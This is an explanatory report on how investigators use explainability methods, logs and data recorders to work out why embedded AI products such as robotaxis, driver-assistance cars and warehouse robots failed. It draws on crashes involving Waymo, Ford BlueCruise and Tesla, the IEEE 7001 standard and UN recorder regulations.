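# Explainability in Failure Analysis and Incident Investigation of Embedded AI Systems

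## Embedded AI systems, how they fail and who investigates

Explainability in AI is the degree to which people can find out why a system produced its output. In incident investigation, the term refers more narrowly to the methods investigators use, after a product containing AI has hurt or nearly hurt someone, to establish what in the system led to the incident.

An embedded AI system is a trained model built into a physical product. It runs largely on the product's own hardware, reads data from sensors and controls actuators (the motors, brakes and other parts that move things). The model learns its behaviour from a large collection of examples that developers supply, often with the right answer attached to each. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those answers closely enough.

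The best-known embedded AI system is the automated car, whose onboard computers turn signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into steering and braking. A surgical navigation device tracks the tip of an instrument inside a patient and shows its position on a scan. Some devices also use a model to outline the anatomy. The output affects the patient through the surgeon, who uses it to guide the instrument. Warehouse robots fetch shelves or pick goods from bins, using models that recognise the goods and should also recognise people walking among the robots.

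An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, at least within set conditions, as in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. Partial automation steers and brakes, but a human driver has to keep watching the road.

Homes also contain such systems, though it is hard to say how many. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product regulator, commissioned a consultancy to survey AI in consumer goods other than vehicles, medicines and food. The resulting desk research, *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024), lists smart speakers, washing machines, refrigerators, ovens, robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, and newer products such as smart glasses, health-tracking rings, talking toys and companion robots for the elderly. In 2023, 45% of UK adults reported owning a smart speaker, up from 29% in 2020. Only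 8% of consumers had a smart washing machine and 4% a smart refrigerator. These figures count "smart" products, and market data rarely separates those that contain a trained model from those that only connect to the internet. Smart speakers also do much of their processing in remote data centres, so they are a borderline case under the definition used here. A robot vacuum cleaner fits much better because it maps a room with its own sensors and drives itself around it.

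### From sensing to braking

Engineers have two broad ways to arrange the software between a sensor and a brake. A modular system divides the work into separate stages whose intermediate outputs people can read. Suppose a pedestrian steps off a kerb in front of an automated car:

1. The sensors deliver images and distance measurements many times a second.
2. Perception software finds objects in them, labels each one (pedestrian, cyclist, parked van) and estimates its position and speed.
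3. Prediction software forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds.
4. Planning software chooses a path and a speed that keep clear of the forecast positions.
5. Control software converts the plan into a steering angle and a brake pressure, and the actuators apply them.

Errors in this chain pass from one stage to the next. If perception labels the pedestrian as a signpost, prediction forecasts no movement and the planner keeps its speed, which is appropriate for the input it received. An investigator with the intermediate outputs can find the stage where the error began. But the stages may be trained networks, so knowing that perception produced the wrong label does not explain why.

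In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps sensor data to actions or planned paths. Developers train the whole network together and do not have to decide in advance which facts about the scene each stage should pass on. This makes failures harder to investigate, because the system may not contain a list of objects anywhere. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated car that is close to this design. A single neural controller steers the car around obstacles on a track, and the paper treats the controller as a black box that can be run but not opened. Many products fall somewhere between an end-to-end network and a system of separate stages. Developers can also train an end-to-end network to output a readable list of objects alongside its planned path, but the list may not reflect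 what determined the path.

### Fault, failure and incident

Engineers had terms for breakdowns long before they put neural networks into products. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never do. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it can lie dormant for years before some circumstance activates it.

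For embedded AI, a failure is behaviour that departs from what the system was required to do, and a fault is the flaw in data, model, code, hardware or procedure that is judged or hypothesized to have caused it. Investigators can observe a failure directly, for example on video, but they have to infer the fault, and others may dispute their conclusion.

In this report, an incident is an event in which a product caused harm or nearly did. The OECD, as quoted by the UK consultants, uses "incident" only for actual harm and calls a near miss a "hazard". The broader sense suits investigators better because a near miss can leave the same evidence as a collision. Not every failure leads to an incident. For example, a robot may misread a box in an empty aisle. An incident can also happen without a failure, such as when a car hits someone after doing everything its designers required of it.

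Establishing what the designers required is often the hard part. *Basic Concepts* allows for two sorts of failure: the system does not comply with its specification, or the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars and robots, uses only the first sort, which suits an algorithm that needs a clear test of pass and fail. This definition is less useful to an investigator, because nobody can write a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers trained a model instead.

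### How a system fails with nothing broken

When an older machine fails, an investigator looks for a snapped cable, a dead sensor or a wrong line of code. There are far fewer such faults to find in a trained model. Its source code mostly describes how to multiply and add, and its behaviour comes from weights, often millions of them, that no person chose individually. The output can be wrong even when the camera works, the processor calculates correctly and the code runs as intended, because nothing in training prepared the model for the input. In that case, inspecting the hardware and reading the code will reveal no fault.

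The UK consultants give the example of a cleaning robot trained in rooms without open stairs and then used in a house that has them. Engineers call this difference between the conditions of training and use distributional shift. Their earlier survey, OPSS's *Study on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Product Safety* (2021), describes a security camera that misses objects at dusk because its training images included too few badly lit scenes. Both cases are hypothetical, but the mechanism is well known. The earlier survey also lists four design errors, identified by researchers at Google Brain, that can make a model unsafe: the wrong objective, the wrong way of measuring performance, insufficient or badly chosen training data, and a model too simple for its task. An inspector examining the hardware or code could miss all four.

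In 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. The drivers were supposed to be supervising, but neither they nor the automation braked or steered away, according to *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the drivers' overreliance on automation contributed to the crashes, and criticised how Ford had implemented the technology. A Ford spokesperson pointed out that the board had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". Michael Graham, the board's vice chair, was concerned that some systems of this type have trouble detecting stationary objects, a limitation that carmakers disclose only in an owner's manual, according to AP's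 *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*.

Given those statements, whether BlueCruise failed depends on how failure is defined. If nobody required it to stop for a stationary car when travelling at nearly 75 mph, the speed of the San Antonio crash, then it met its specification. The fault would then lie in the specification, or in the assumption that a driver with their hands off the wheel would be watching the road. The absence of broken equipment also leaves open whether the software never detected the stopped cars or detected them and discounted them, which are faults that need different repairs.

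This difficulty is generally called opacity. In 2021 the consultants described two levels of it. Buyers often do not know that a product contains AI, and the workings of the more complex models are obscure even to specialists. The consultants then listed opacity as a basic characteristic of AI, but by 2024 they had reclassified it as a consequence of adaptivity, since a system that infers its own patterns from data will produce outputs that people cannot easily interpret. They warn that even the developers may be unable to explain a failure. A manufacturer can be in a worse position because, according to one industry interviewee, some companies build ready-trained models into their products without seeing the training data or the details of the model.

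However, the consultants found little evidence of actual harm from AI in consumer goods. An OECD monitor of news reports listed 11,536 AI incidents and hazards worldwide, of which 167 fell under consumer products. Four of those concerned the UK between December 2017 and June 2024, and none involved a household appliance. This is weak evidence of safety because the monitor relies on the press, and the consultants had suggested in 2021 that cases are scarce partly because people struggle to work out what role the AI played. An oven fire that nobody traces to a model, for example, is not counted. In March 2026 the regulator was still asking researchers what methods would support an incident database for smart homes (OPSS, *OPSS areas of research interest*, 2026).

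### Who investigates, and what each wants

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi with nobody inside hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Several bodies can examine the same event for different purposes, as they did after this crash.

The NTSB is a safety board that gathers and analyses facts, determines a probable cause and issues recommendations, usually within 12 to 24 months, according to its *The Investigative Process*. Probable cause is the board's formal finding of why an accident happened, and it does not assign legal liability. The board does not investigate crimes, and the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, describes its investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". Companies can take part as "parties", so Waymo's engineers can supply knowledge that the board lacks about a system in which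 Waymo has an obvious stake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives only preliminary facts. By April 2026 the board had completed only two investigations of crashes involving an automated driving system, one of a shuttle in Las Vegas in 2017 and one of a test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*.

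A defect regulator investigates whether products already on the road are unsafe enough to need a recall. For cars in the United States, that regulator is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which opened its own inquiry five days after the crash, covering an estimated 3,067 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the inquiry as examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time and what Waymo intends its cars to do in such places.

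Manufacturers want to repair the product but also to defend it. In Waymo's account, summarised in Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and a peer-reviewed model predicted that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if the model is right, the comparison covers only what the car did once the child appeared. NHTSA is also asking whether the car should have been doing 17 mph past a line of waiting vehicles at that hour. The limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet back. When a manufacturer accepts that something needs fixing, the repair may be a software update, as when Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 after NHTSA began looking into robotaxis passing school buses in Austin.

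Courts decide who is liable for damages and whether anyone committed a crime. Prosecutors charged the Mustang driver in Philadelphia with homicide while driving under the influence. In civil claims, the injured person normally bears the burden of proof. The UK consultants point out that this burden becomes harder to meet when software updates or new data have changed the product since its sale.

### What happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat

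Investigations with these different aims address the same three questions. Even establishing what happened can be difficult. The driver of a Tesla that ran into a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026 and killed a woman inside told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reported in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that NTSB investigators found he had overridden it by pushing the accelerator to the floor. Official accounts can differ too. In its opening notice on Santa Monica, NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, working from video, described her getting out of a car in a queue at a stop sign and crossing in front of it.

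Yaacov and colleagues argue that why a failure happened and how to prevent a repeat are separate questions, and that neither answer follows from the other. Changing conditions that are enough to reproduce a crash may not prevent it, because another combination of conditions in the same scene might also cause it.

Investigators can draw on six kinds of explanation:

- Recorded decisions are the system's own log of what it detected, predicted and chose at the time.
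- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score, meant to show how much it contributed to the output.
- A counterfactual states what would have happened had something been different, such as the pedestrian's coat.
- A verbal account is a description in ordinary language, which a model generates.
- A trace to training data identifies the examples, or the gaps between them, that led to the behaviour.
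- An account of internal representations describes what signals inside the network stand for and which of them drove the output.

Most of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact. Such an explanation can be plausible (it sounds right to the reader) without being faithful (it does not describe what determined the output). This risk is smaller with a log of sensor readings.

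In a hypothetical incident, a warehouse robot brakes hard near a worker and throws its load onto the floor. The supervisor's screen shows the explanation "stopped for pedestrian", which everyone finds plausible. An engineer then runs the recorded images through the system again with the worker edited out, and the robot still brakes. When the engineer restores the worker and edits out a strip of reflective tape on the floor, the robot drives on. The faithful explanation is therefore that the robot braked because of the tape. A manager who trusted the plausible explanation would have moved the walkway, and the robot would have kept dropping its load at the tape.

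## What an investigation needs from an explanation

Most research on explaining automated vehicles focuses on explanations for users or for technical experts. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze, 2024) distinguishes simple verbal or visual explanations that help users judge how far to trust the car from technical explanations that help experts improve the model. An accident investigator instead has to explain a past event that the people involved disagree about, and the finding has to lead to a repair that works.

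### One collision, four possible causes

A hypothetical warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when a worker steps out from behind a rack 4 metres ahead and crouches to pick up a label. The robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it has 3 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to detect him and start braking. Video from a ceiling camera shows that it began to slow only half a metre short of him and hit him at about 1.4 metres per second.

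The investigators have four candidate causes. Low sun through the loading door may have blinded the robot's camera. The training images may have included too few crouching people. The detector gives each possible person a score between 0 and 1, and the software ignores any score below a threshold of 0.7, which may have been too high. Or the software may have detected the worker in time but the robot braked late because of a slow planner or worn brakes.

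The ceiling video fits all four. The glare could have cleared at the last moment. A detector with little training on crouching people could have recognised one only at close range, and a middling score could have crept past 0.7 as the worker filled the picture. Worn brakes could simply have been slow to bite. A verbal explanation such as "the robot did not react in time" is true in every case and helps nobody choose a repair. Other observations would tell the causes apart:

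| Possible cause | Observation that would single it out | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor glare | The worker is washed out in the recorded frames, and the same detector finds him at the normal distance in frames of the scene without the sun | A lens hood or a second type of sensor |
| Gap in training data | The frames are clear but his score stays near zero; the detector also misses other crouching people, though it finds standing ones in the same spot; the training set has hardly any crouching people | New images and retraining |
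| Threshold too high | The frames are clear and his score stayed around 0.6 for more than a second | A lower threshold |
| Late braking | The software accepted the detection at 3.5 metres, but the robot began to slow a second and a half later | A faster planner or new brakes |

A failure can have several overlapping causes. A score of 0.6 is consistent with a threshold that was too high, a detector that needed more images of crouching people, or both. If an engineer reruns the recorded frames with the threshold at 0.5 and the robot stops in time, a lower threshold would have prevented this collision. It may still be the wrong repair, since the robot might then also halt for shadows on the floor. Glare may also be only one of several causes, because a detector trained on more sunlit scenes might have worked despite it. In such cases the investigators have to report more than one contributing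 cause.

### Seven requirements

The example yields seven requirements for an explanation:

1. It concerns one past event and the exact software version involved. A detector may miss crouching people often, and something else may still have caused this collision.
2. It is faithful. "Low sun" will sound plausible to anyone who stood in the warehouse that afternoon, whether or not the sun affected the detector.
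3. It separates rival causes that call for different repairs.
4. It covers the whole system, including people. A site manager may have raised the threshold because the robot kept stopping for pallets, and no analysis of the network would reveal that.
5. Another party can reproduce it from the same evidence.
6. It states how uncertain it is.
7. It resists shaping by anyone with an interest in the result. The manufacturer would probably prefer glare to a gap in its training data.

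Most of these needs apply to any accident investigation. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, tried out the process on a robot accident staged in a mock warehouse. Two volunteers who did not know the script investigated it. Another volunteer, playing a worker called Paul, wore a powered exoskeleton, which adds strength to the wearer's arms. Paul scuffled with a co-worker, who fell. Paul then went back to lifting boxes alone, against his manager's advice, and a box fell on him.

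The investigators interviewed six people and examined a log of 12 values per second from the exoskeleton. Every value dropped to zero at the time of Paul's accident, so they concluded with high confidence that the power had failed. This was correct, as the organisers had cut the power. The log contained no arm movements during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul had not pushed anyone. But a fault had kept the muscle sensors' readings out of the log, and the investigators reported low confidence. They recommended changes to procedures as well as to the machine. Co-workers should keep a minimum distance, a manager's instruction to stop work should be binding, and the exoskeleton should not freeze under load when it loses power.

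A power cut is easy to investigate because it leaves an unmistakable trace, and investigators don't have to work out why a network produced a particular output, such as a score of 0.6 for a crouching man.

Trained models also make the requirement about versions harder to meet, because the manufacturer may update the software between the incident and the investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a behaviour and the model version, settings and context that produced it. Without one, investigators have to assume that the model they are testing is the one that caused the harm. A draft standard for robot data recorders by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, falls short of this. It has an optional field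 for the version of the robot but no dedicated field for the version of any model inside it. Embedded systems have one advantage over online services, which is that the robot carries its own copy of the model. Investigators who impound the robot and disconnect it from the network may still have the version that was running when it hit the worker.

Even the right version may not repeat the failure when it is replayed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list input preprocessing, settings and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) among the things that can change the result. If the robot hits the simulated worker in 70 runs out of 100, the investigators should report that figure, not just one of the 70 runs.

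### The levels of IEEE 7001

Engineers have to design much of this into a product before anything goes wrong. IEEE, an engineering association that also issues standards, has written one on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft, which defines transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of a behaviour and meaningful to the person receiving it. It sets separate levels for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. In the shortened version for robots that they published, the levels for accident investigators are cumulative:

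| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during the accident, which they can play back |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
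| 5 | Tools from the robot's designers that help to visualise the log |

In the case of the struck worker, the camera frames in a level 2 log would show any glare, and comparing the brake command with the wheel speed would reveal worn brakes. A level 3 log would add that the robot decided to keep going. Neither log would let investigators tell the training gap from the high threshold, because that requires knowing why the robot kept going. Level 4 is the first to require a reason, so it is the first to involve explainability, although the draft uses that word only for what non-experts can access. Winfield and colleagues point out that logging reasons requires access to processes inside the robot's control system, which its ordinary software interface would not normally provide.

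Level 4 is fairly easy to meet for a robot that follows hand-written rules. Robohub's *Back to robot coding part 2 the ethical black box* gives a sample log entry for a small research robot: a code for "turn left", an angle of 40 degrees and the reason "avoid obstacle right". A programmer can write the rule and its label together, so the logged reason is faithful as long as the code is correct. A trained network has no such rule to label. The log must either include intermediate values, such as the score of 0.6, or contain a post-hoc explanation from a separate method, which may be wrong. The people drafting the standard discussed this problem. Some information is unusable without context, but a system that interprets its own behaviour may introduce bias or errors into the record.

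The published definition of level 4 also does not specify how detailed a reason has to be. Both "no person detected" and "possible person, score 0.6, threshold 0.7" would seem to satisfy it, but only the second would help the investigators. Winfield and colleagues do not think every product needs level 4. They accept level 3 for a fictional vacuum robot in a hospital because it has few behaviours and does not learn. The case for level 4 is much stronger for a robot that relies on a trained detector to avoid hitting people.

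IEEE (2022) published the final standard, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022, and it is still active. The final version keeps five levels for each group and still includes investigators, according to IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. That summary does not list what each level requires, so the table above uses the draft, and the final wording may differ. IEEE says the standard is based on the principle that people should always be able to understand why and how a system behaved as it did.

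The standard gives manufacturers little help in achieving this. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises it for not specifying how to structure the data on individual events. The drafters had acknowledged this limitation, since the draft described the recorder only in very general terms. A product could also comply by reaching level 1 for a single group, although the drafters warned that a claim of compliance without further detail would be misleading. The 2022 recorder draft does specify a data format, but makes the field for a decision and its reason optional.

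### How access limits the conclusion

A good log is of no use to an investigator who cannot get hold of it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore classify investigations by what the investigator can reach. White-box access means having the model's weights, its training data and the process that produced it. With grey-box access, the investigator has logs, settings and other records of the deployed system but not the model's internals. Black-box access is limited to inputs, outputs and visible behaviour. They then set out what each kind of access allows at four stages of an investigation. In condensed form:

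| Stage | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, training data, settings and logs | Logs, settings and records of actions | Inputs, outputs and timing; anything more depends on the provider's cooperation |
| Preservation | Digital fingerprints of weights and data, which expose later changes | Dated copies of logs and settings that keep changing | Records of inputs and outputs and the reported version; the provider may update the model without notice |
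| Analysis | Tracing behaviour to training data, comparing weights, examining internal signals | Matching logs against each other, replaying inputs through the parts within reach | Tests of behaviour, or a substitute model that imitates the original |
| Reporting | A causal account that others can reproduce | A partial reconstruction with probable causes | Low-confidence findings about behaviour |

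The running example is an invented software assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model traces the behaviour to corrupted training examples and reports high confidence. The financial firm can test some rival explanations, but only against its own logs and records, and it reports medium confidence. An outside regulator can show that the harmful behaviour is systematic but cannot tell whether it originates in the model or in the inputs, so its confidence in any cause is low.

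The same limits apply to the warehouse robot. A safety inspector with black-box access could drive an identical robot at dummies, with and without the sun in its camera, and measure when it brakes. If it stopped late only for crouching dummies, the inspector would have reason to suspect the training data. But a high threshold could produce the same pattern if crouching people tend to score a little lower than standing ones. With grey-box access to the logged scores and the threshold, the inspector could see how close the robot came to classifying the worker as a person. Someone has to search the training set to find out how many crouching people it contained, and usually only the developer can.

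White-box access does not guarantee an answer either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat the results of methods such as training-data attribution as indicators, not as automatic proof of a cause. Access is also often incomplete, and an investigator may have the weights but not the training data. They describe their workflow as a first scaffold that has not yet been evaluated on a collection of real investigations, and they developed it mainly for online language models. But they also observe that the party harmed often has the least access to the evidence that could best explain the harm, and this applies to products too.

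People outside the investigation usually have even less information. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public incident databases lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. When developers keep their incident reports private, nobody else can check the causes they found.

### When the explainer has a stake

This problem is worst in court, because the defendant often holds the evidence. Some legal scholars nevertheless think judges could decide AI cases under existing law if explainability methods were combined with the accident analysis that courts already accept. Negligence in English law requires a factual cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. It also requires a legal cause, meaning the type of harm was foreseeable and nothing broke the chain between the conduct and the injury. Accident analysts already reconstruct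 events and trace them to root causes, and forensic specialists preserve and examine digital evidence. The scholars want those specialists to use explainability methods too.

In one of their examples, a human driver deliberately veers towards an automated car to see how it will react. The car swerves into another lane and hits a third party. Investigators can establish who moved where from tyre marks and vehicle data. A simulation built from the recorded data, together with counterfactuals, could help them establish whether the car had detected the third party and what it predicted the reckless driver would do next. Explanations produced before an accident also matter because they bear on what was foreseeable. If a robot maker's own tests had shown that its detector missed crouching people, the maker would struggle to argue that the warehouse collision was unforeseeable.

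Under English strict liability for products, as the scholars describe it, a claimant usually has to show only that the product did not work as it should, not why it failed. Where a court does need to know why, the scholars assume that the methods can supply the answer. They illustrate the methods on hypothetical accidents but do not run them. They also recognise that a dishonest company could show an auditor a simplified model that imitates the real one but behaves better. They know of no algorithm that can detect this on its own, so they rely on human investigators to catch it.

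In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) consider situations in which the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests, such as a bank and a rejected loan applicant. They argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output, so several explanations can be equally defensible even when the explainer is honest. When they applied four explanation methods to the same prediction about the same person, the results differed markedly. On a standard credit data set, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Explanations also depended on the choice of model. For two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions on a diabetes data set, the explanations could be quite different even for a case on which the models agreed.

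A company can therefore choose whichever method, settings, model and comparison data produce the most convenient explanation, without lying. The warehouse robot's manufacturer, for instance, could try several attribution methods and submit the result that highlights the sunlit floor. An outsider would struggle to prove that choice wrong, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare it with.

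The argument applies only partly to incident investigation. Bordt and colleagues studied tables of data used for decisions about individuals, and they consider explanations useful for debugging, which they count as cooperative. A manufacturer trying to stop its robots from hitting people is debugging, but it may also be expecting a lawsuit, and the same engineers may be working on both the fix and the lawsuit. The NTSB faces a similar conflict when it lets companies take part in its investigations.

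Some questions also have firmer answers than others. An engineer can check whether the robot would have stopped with the threshold at 0.5 by rerunning the recorded frames and counting how often it stops. It is harder to settle how much each part of an image contributed to a score of 0.6, because the answer depends on how one defines a contribution. Someone with a stake in the outcome could still choose which changes to test and leave out the embarrassing ones. Investigators can guard against that by testing every candidate cause that has its own repair.

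Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. If an examiner can query the system, they advise ignoring the company's explanations and testing the system directly. They accept that such tests may resemble explanation algorithms, provided the examiner designs and runs them. So they object mostly to the company doing the explaining, and independent investigators can still use many of the same methods. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may lack the resources. With a physical product, investigators may need the manufacturer's simulator to rerun the event, and they can replay the original camera frames only if the robot saved them.

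## Recording what the system sensed and decided

A product's designers decide what it will save long before any collision. The chain from sensor to brake offers seven kinds of record. For the robot that hit the crouching worker, they would be:

| Record | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Camera frames, distance measurements | Whether glare washed the worker out |
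| Detected objects | Possible person, score 0.6, 3.5 metres ahead | Whether perception found him, and when |
| Predicted paths | His forecast position over the next three seconds | Whether the robot expected him to keep clear |
| Chosen plan | Continue along the aisle at 2 metres per second | Whether the planner reacted to him |
| Actuator commands | Brake request, with the measured wheel speed | Whether the brakes obeyed |
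| Software version | Build number and a digital fingerprint of the weights | Which model to test |
| Operator input | Stop button, joystick, changes to settings | Whether a person intervened, or had raised the threshold |

An end-to-end system may produce no data for the second and third rows. The raw sensor data then matters more, because investigators can find out what the network responded to only by running it again on that data.

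### What storage, bandwidth and privacy rule out

Raw sensor data also takes up the most storage. Suppose a car has eight cameras, each producing 30 frames a second at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 3 bytes per pixel. One camera generates 1920 × 1080 × 3 × 30 ≈ 187 million bytes per second. All eight generate about 1.5 gigabytes per second, or 5.4 terabytes an hour. Video compression might reduce this to 1 megabyte per second per camera, or 29 gigabytes an hour for all eight.

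An object list takes much less space than video. If the car tracks 50 objects, describes each with 16 numbers of 4 bytes (type, score, position, size, speed and so on) and updates them 10 times a second, the list takes 50 × 16 × 4 × 10 = 32,000 bytes per second, or 115 megabytes an hour. The compressed video needs 250 times as much space and the raw video about 47,000 times as much. Sending the compressed video to a data centre would also use 64 megabits per second of mobile bandwidth per car.

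One compromise is to keep the object list for a long time and overwrite the video unless something triggers a save, but an ordinary object list contains only what the detector accepted. If the worker scored 0.6 against a threshold of 0.7, he is missing from the list, just as he would be if sun glare had hidden him from the camera. Designers could fix part of this by also logging the candidates that fell below the threshold. Even 1,000 candidates in the same format would take 640,000 bytes per second, less than a tenth of the compressed video. That log would reveal a threshold set too high, but investigators would still need the frames to tell glare from a gap in the training data, since either can push a score close to zero.

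Privacy is the other reason to drop data. Cars film passers-by, and a robot vacuum cleaner may film the inside of a home. The UN's rules for event data recorders in cars exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An investigator may therefore need other evidence to show that a recording came from a particular crash.

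### Recorders in aircraft and cars

Larger aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, according to Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for robot recorders. Early models logged navigation data, the position of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones log more than 1,000 values, including the autopilot's settings, and typically keep the last 25 hours. The recorded settings and sensor readings can come close to explaining a conventional autopilot's decision, because engineers can work out from them what its control rules should have done, but a trained network has no such rules to check against.

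*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025), a summary of work for the UK government, points out that a car's event data recorder typically records only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering association SAE International, adopts the car recorder's window of 5 seconds before the event. It adds up to 250 milliseconds afterwards for the impact and rollover sensors, because the crash may disable sensors or wiring.

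A recording of the last 5 seconds before a collision can miss earlier alerts to the driver. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises a UK paper about a collision that the NTSB investigated. The car issued a first alert for 5 seconds, a second for 8 seconds and then a third telling the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A 5-second recording would have started after the first alert ended, so it could not have shown how long the driver had been ignoring the alerts.

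The interval between readings also matters. In March 2026 a UN working group chose 10 readings a second instead of 2 for the next version of the car recorder rules, although the industry objected to the burden. At 70 mph, a car travels about 16 metres between readings at 2 readings a second, and about 3 metres at 10.

### Storage for automated driving

The car recorder was not designed to show whether the person or the software was driving, so UN Regulation 157, the rules for automated lane keeping, requires a separate data storage system for automated driving. It logs events, each with a time and, where relevant, a reason. For example, an entry for deactivation shows whether the driver used the off switch or overrode the lane keeping system with the steering wheel, accelerator or brake. The software version in use at the time must also be identifiable.

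According to Chen and Hynd, such storage generally logs whether the automated system was in control, whether it prompted the person to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre, and whether it detected a collision or a serious fault. In Great Britain, if the log confirms that the system was in control, liability falls on the company authorised to put the car on the road rather than the person in the driving seat. A triggering event such as a collision also starts a more detailed recording. Chen and Hynd say this helps to answer "what happened?" and "how did the ADS respond?", but they do not list the question of why it responded that way.

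The newest UN rules go further. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the same requirements for automated driving under two international agreements. All the vehicles they cover must carry a data storage system (UN News, 2026). The system must log events and record a series of readings around a collision, including the car's motion and sensor information. In February the working group had approved definitions for recording detected objects. It also agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Compressed images from the eight cameras above would take up 112 megabytes over those 14 seconds, so the cost of storage is a weak argument against saving them.

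The working group was still discussing near misses in 2026, so a car that detects a pedestrian far too late and narrowly avoids her may save no images. In February the group also failed to agree on whether the storage should survive a fire.

None of this binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft, numbered Regulation 185, on July 30, 2026. It will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong to the other agreement. Under that agreement, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and can decline by giving its reasons in writing.

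China's own mandatory recorder standard, GB 44497-2024, has been in force since January 2026. The country is also drafting mandatory national standards that add detail to the global rules for cars that drive themselves under set conditions, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

| Recorder | When it records | Who was driving? | Why did the software act as it did? |
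|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flight data recorder | Continuously | Yes, from the controls and autopilot settings | Largely, for a conventional autopilot |
| Car event data recorder | Usually when the airbags deploy | Sometimes, from the pedals and steering | No |
| Storage under UN Regulation 157 | At listed events | Yes | No |
| Storage under draft UN Regulation 185 | At listed events, with images and readings around a trigger | Yes | In part, from the images and detected objects |

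Even under Regulation 185, investigators would have to infer why the system failed. Images and an object list can show that a pedestrian was in plain view and that the software did not list her, which narrows the fault to perception. Finding out why the detector missed her takes further analysis.

### A pedal at 100%

A few simple readings were enough to establish much of what happened in the crash in Katy, Texas. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla drove along a residential street with a 30 mph limit, went straight at an intersection where it had to turn right, and hit a house at more than 70 mph. According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver assistance software, before he overrode it, which confirms part of what he told police. Data recovered from the car showed the accelerator pedal at 100%.

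The pedal reading cast doubt on the driver's account, which a log showing only whether the software was on or off could have supported. A recorder therefore has to log the driver's inputs as well as the software's status, because the driver and the software can act on the car at the same time.

The pedal reading does not show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, and a log of the car's controls would look the same if he had meant to speed up. The reading also does not show whether the car should have accepted full throttle on a street that ended in front of a house. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined a probable cause.

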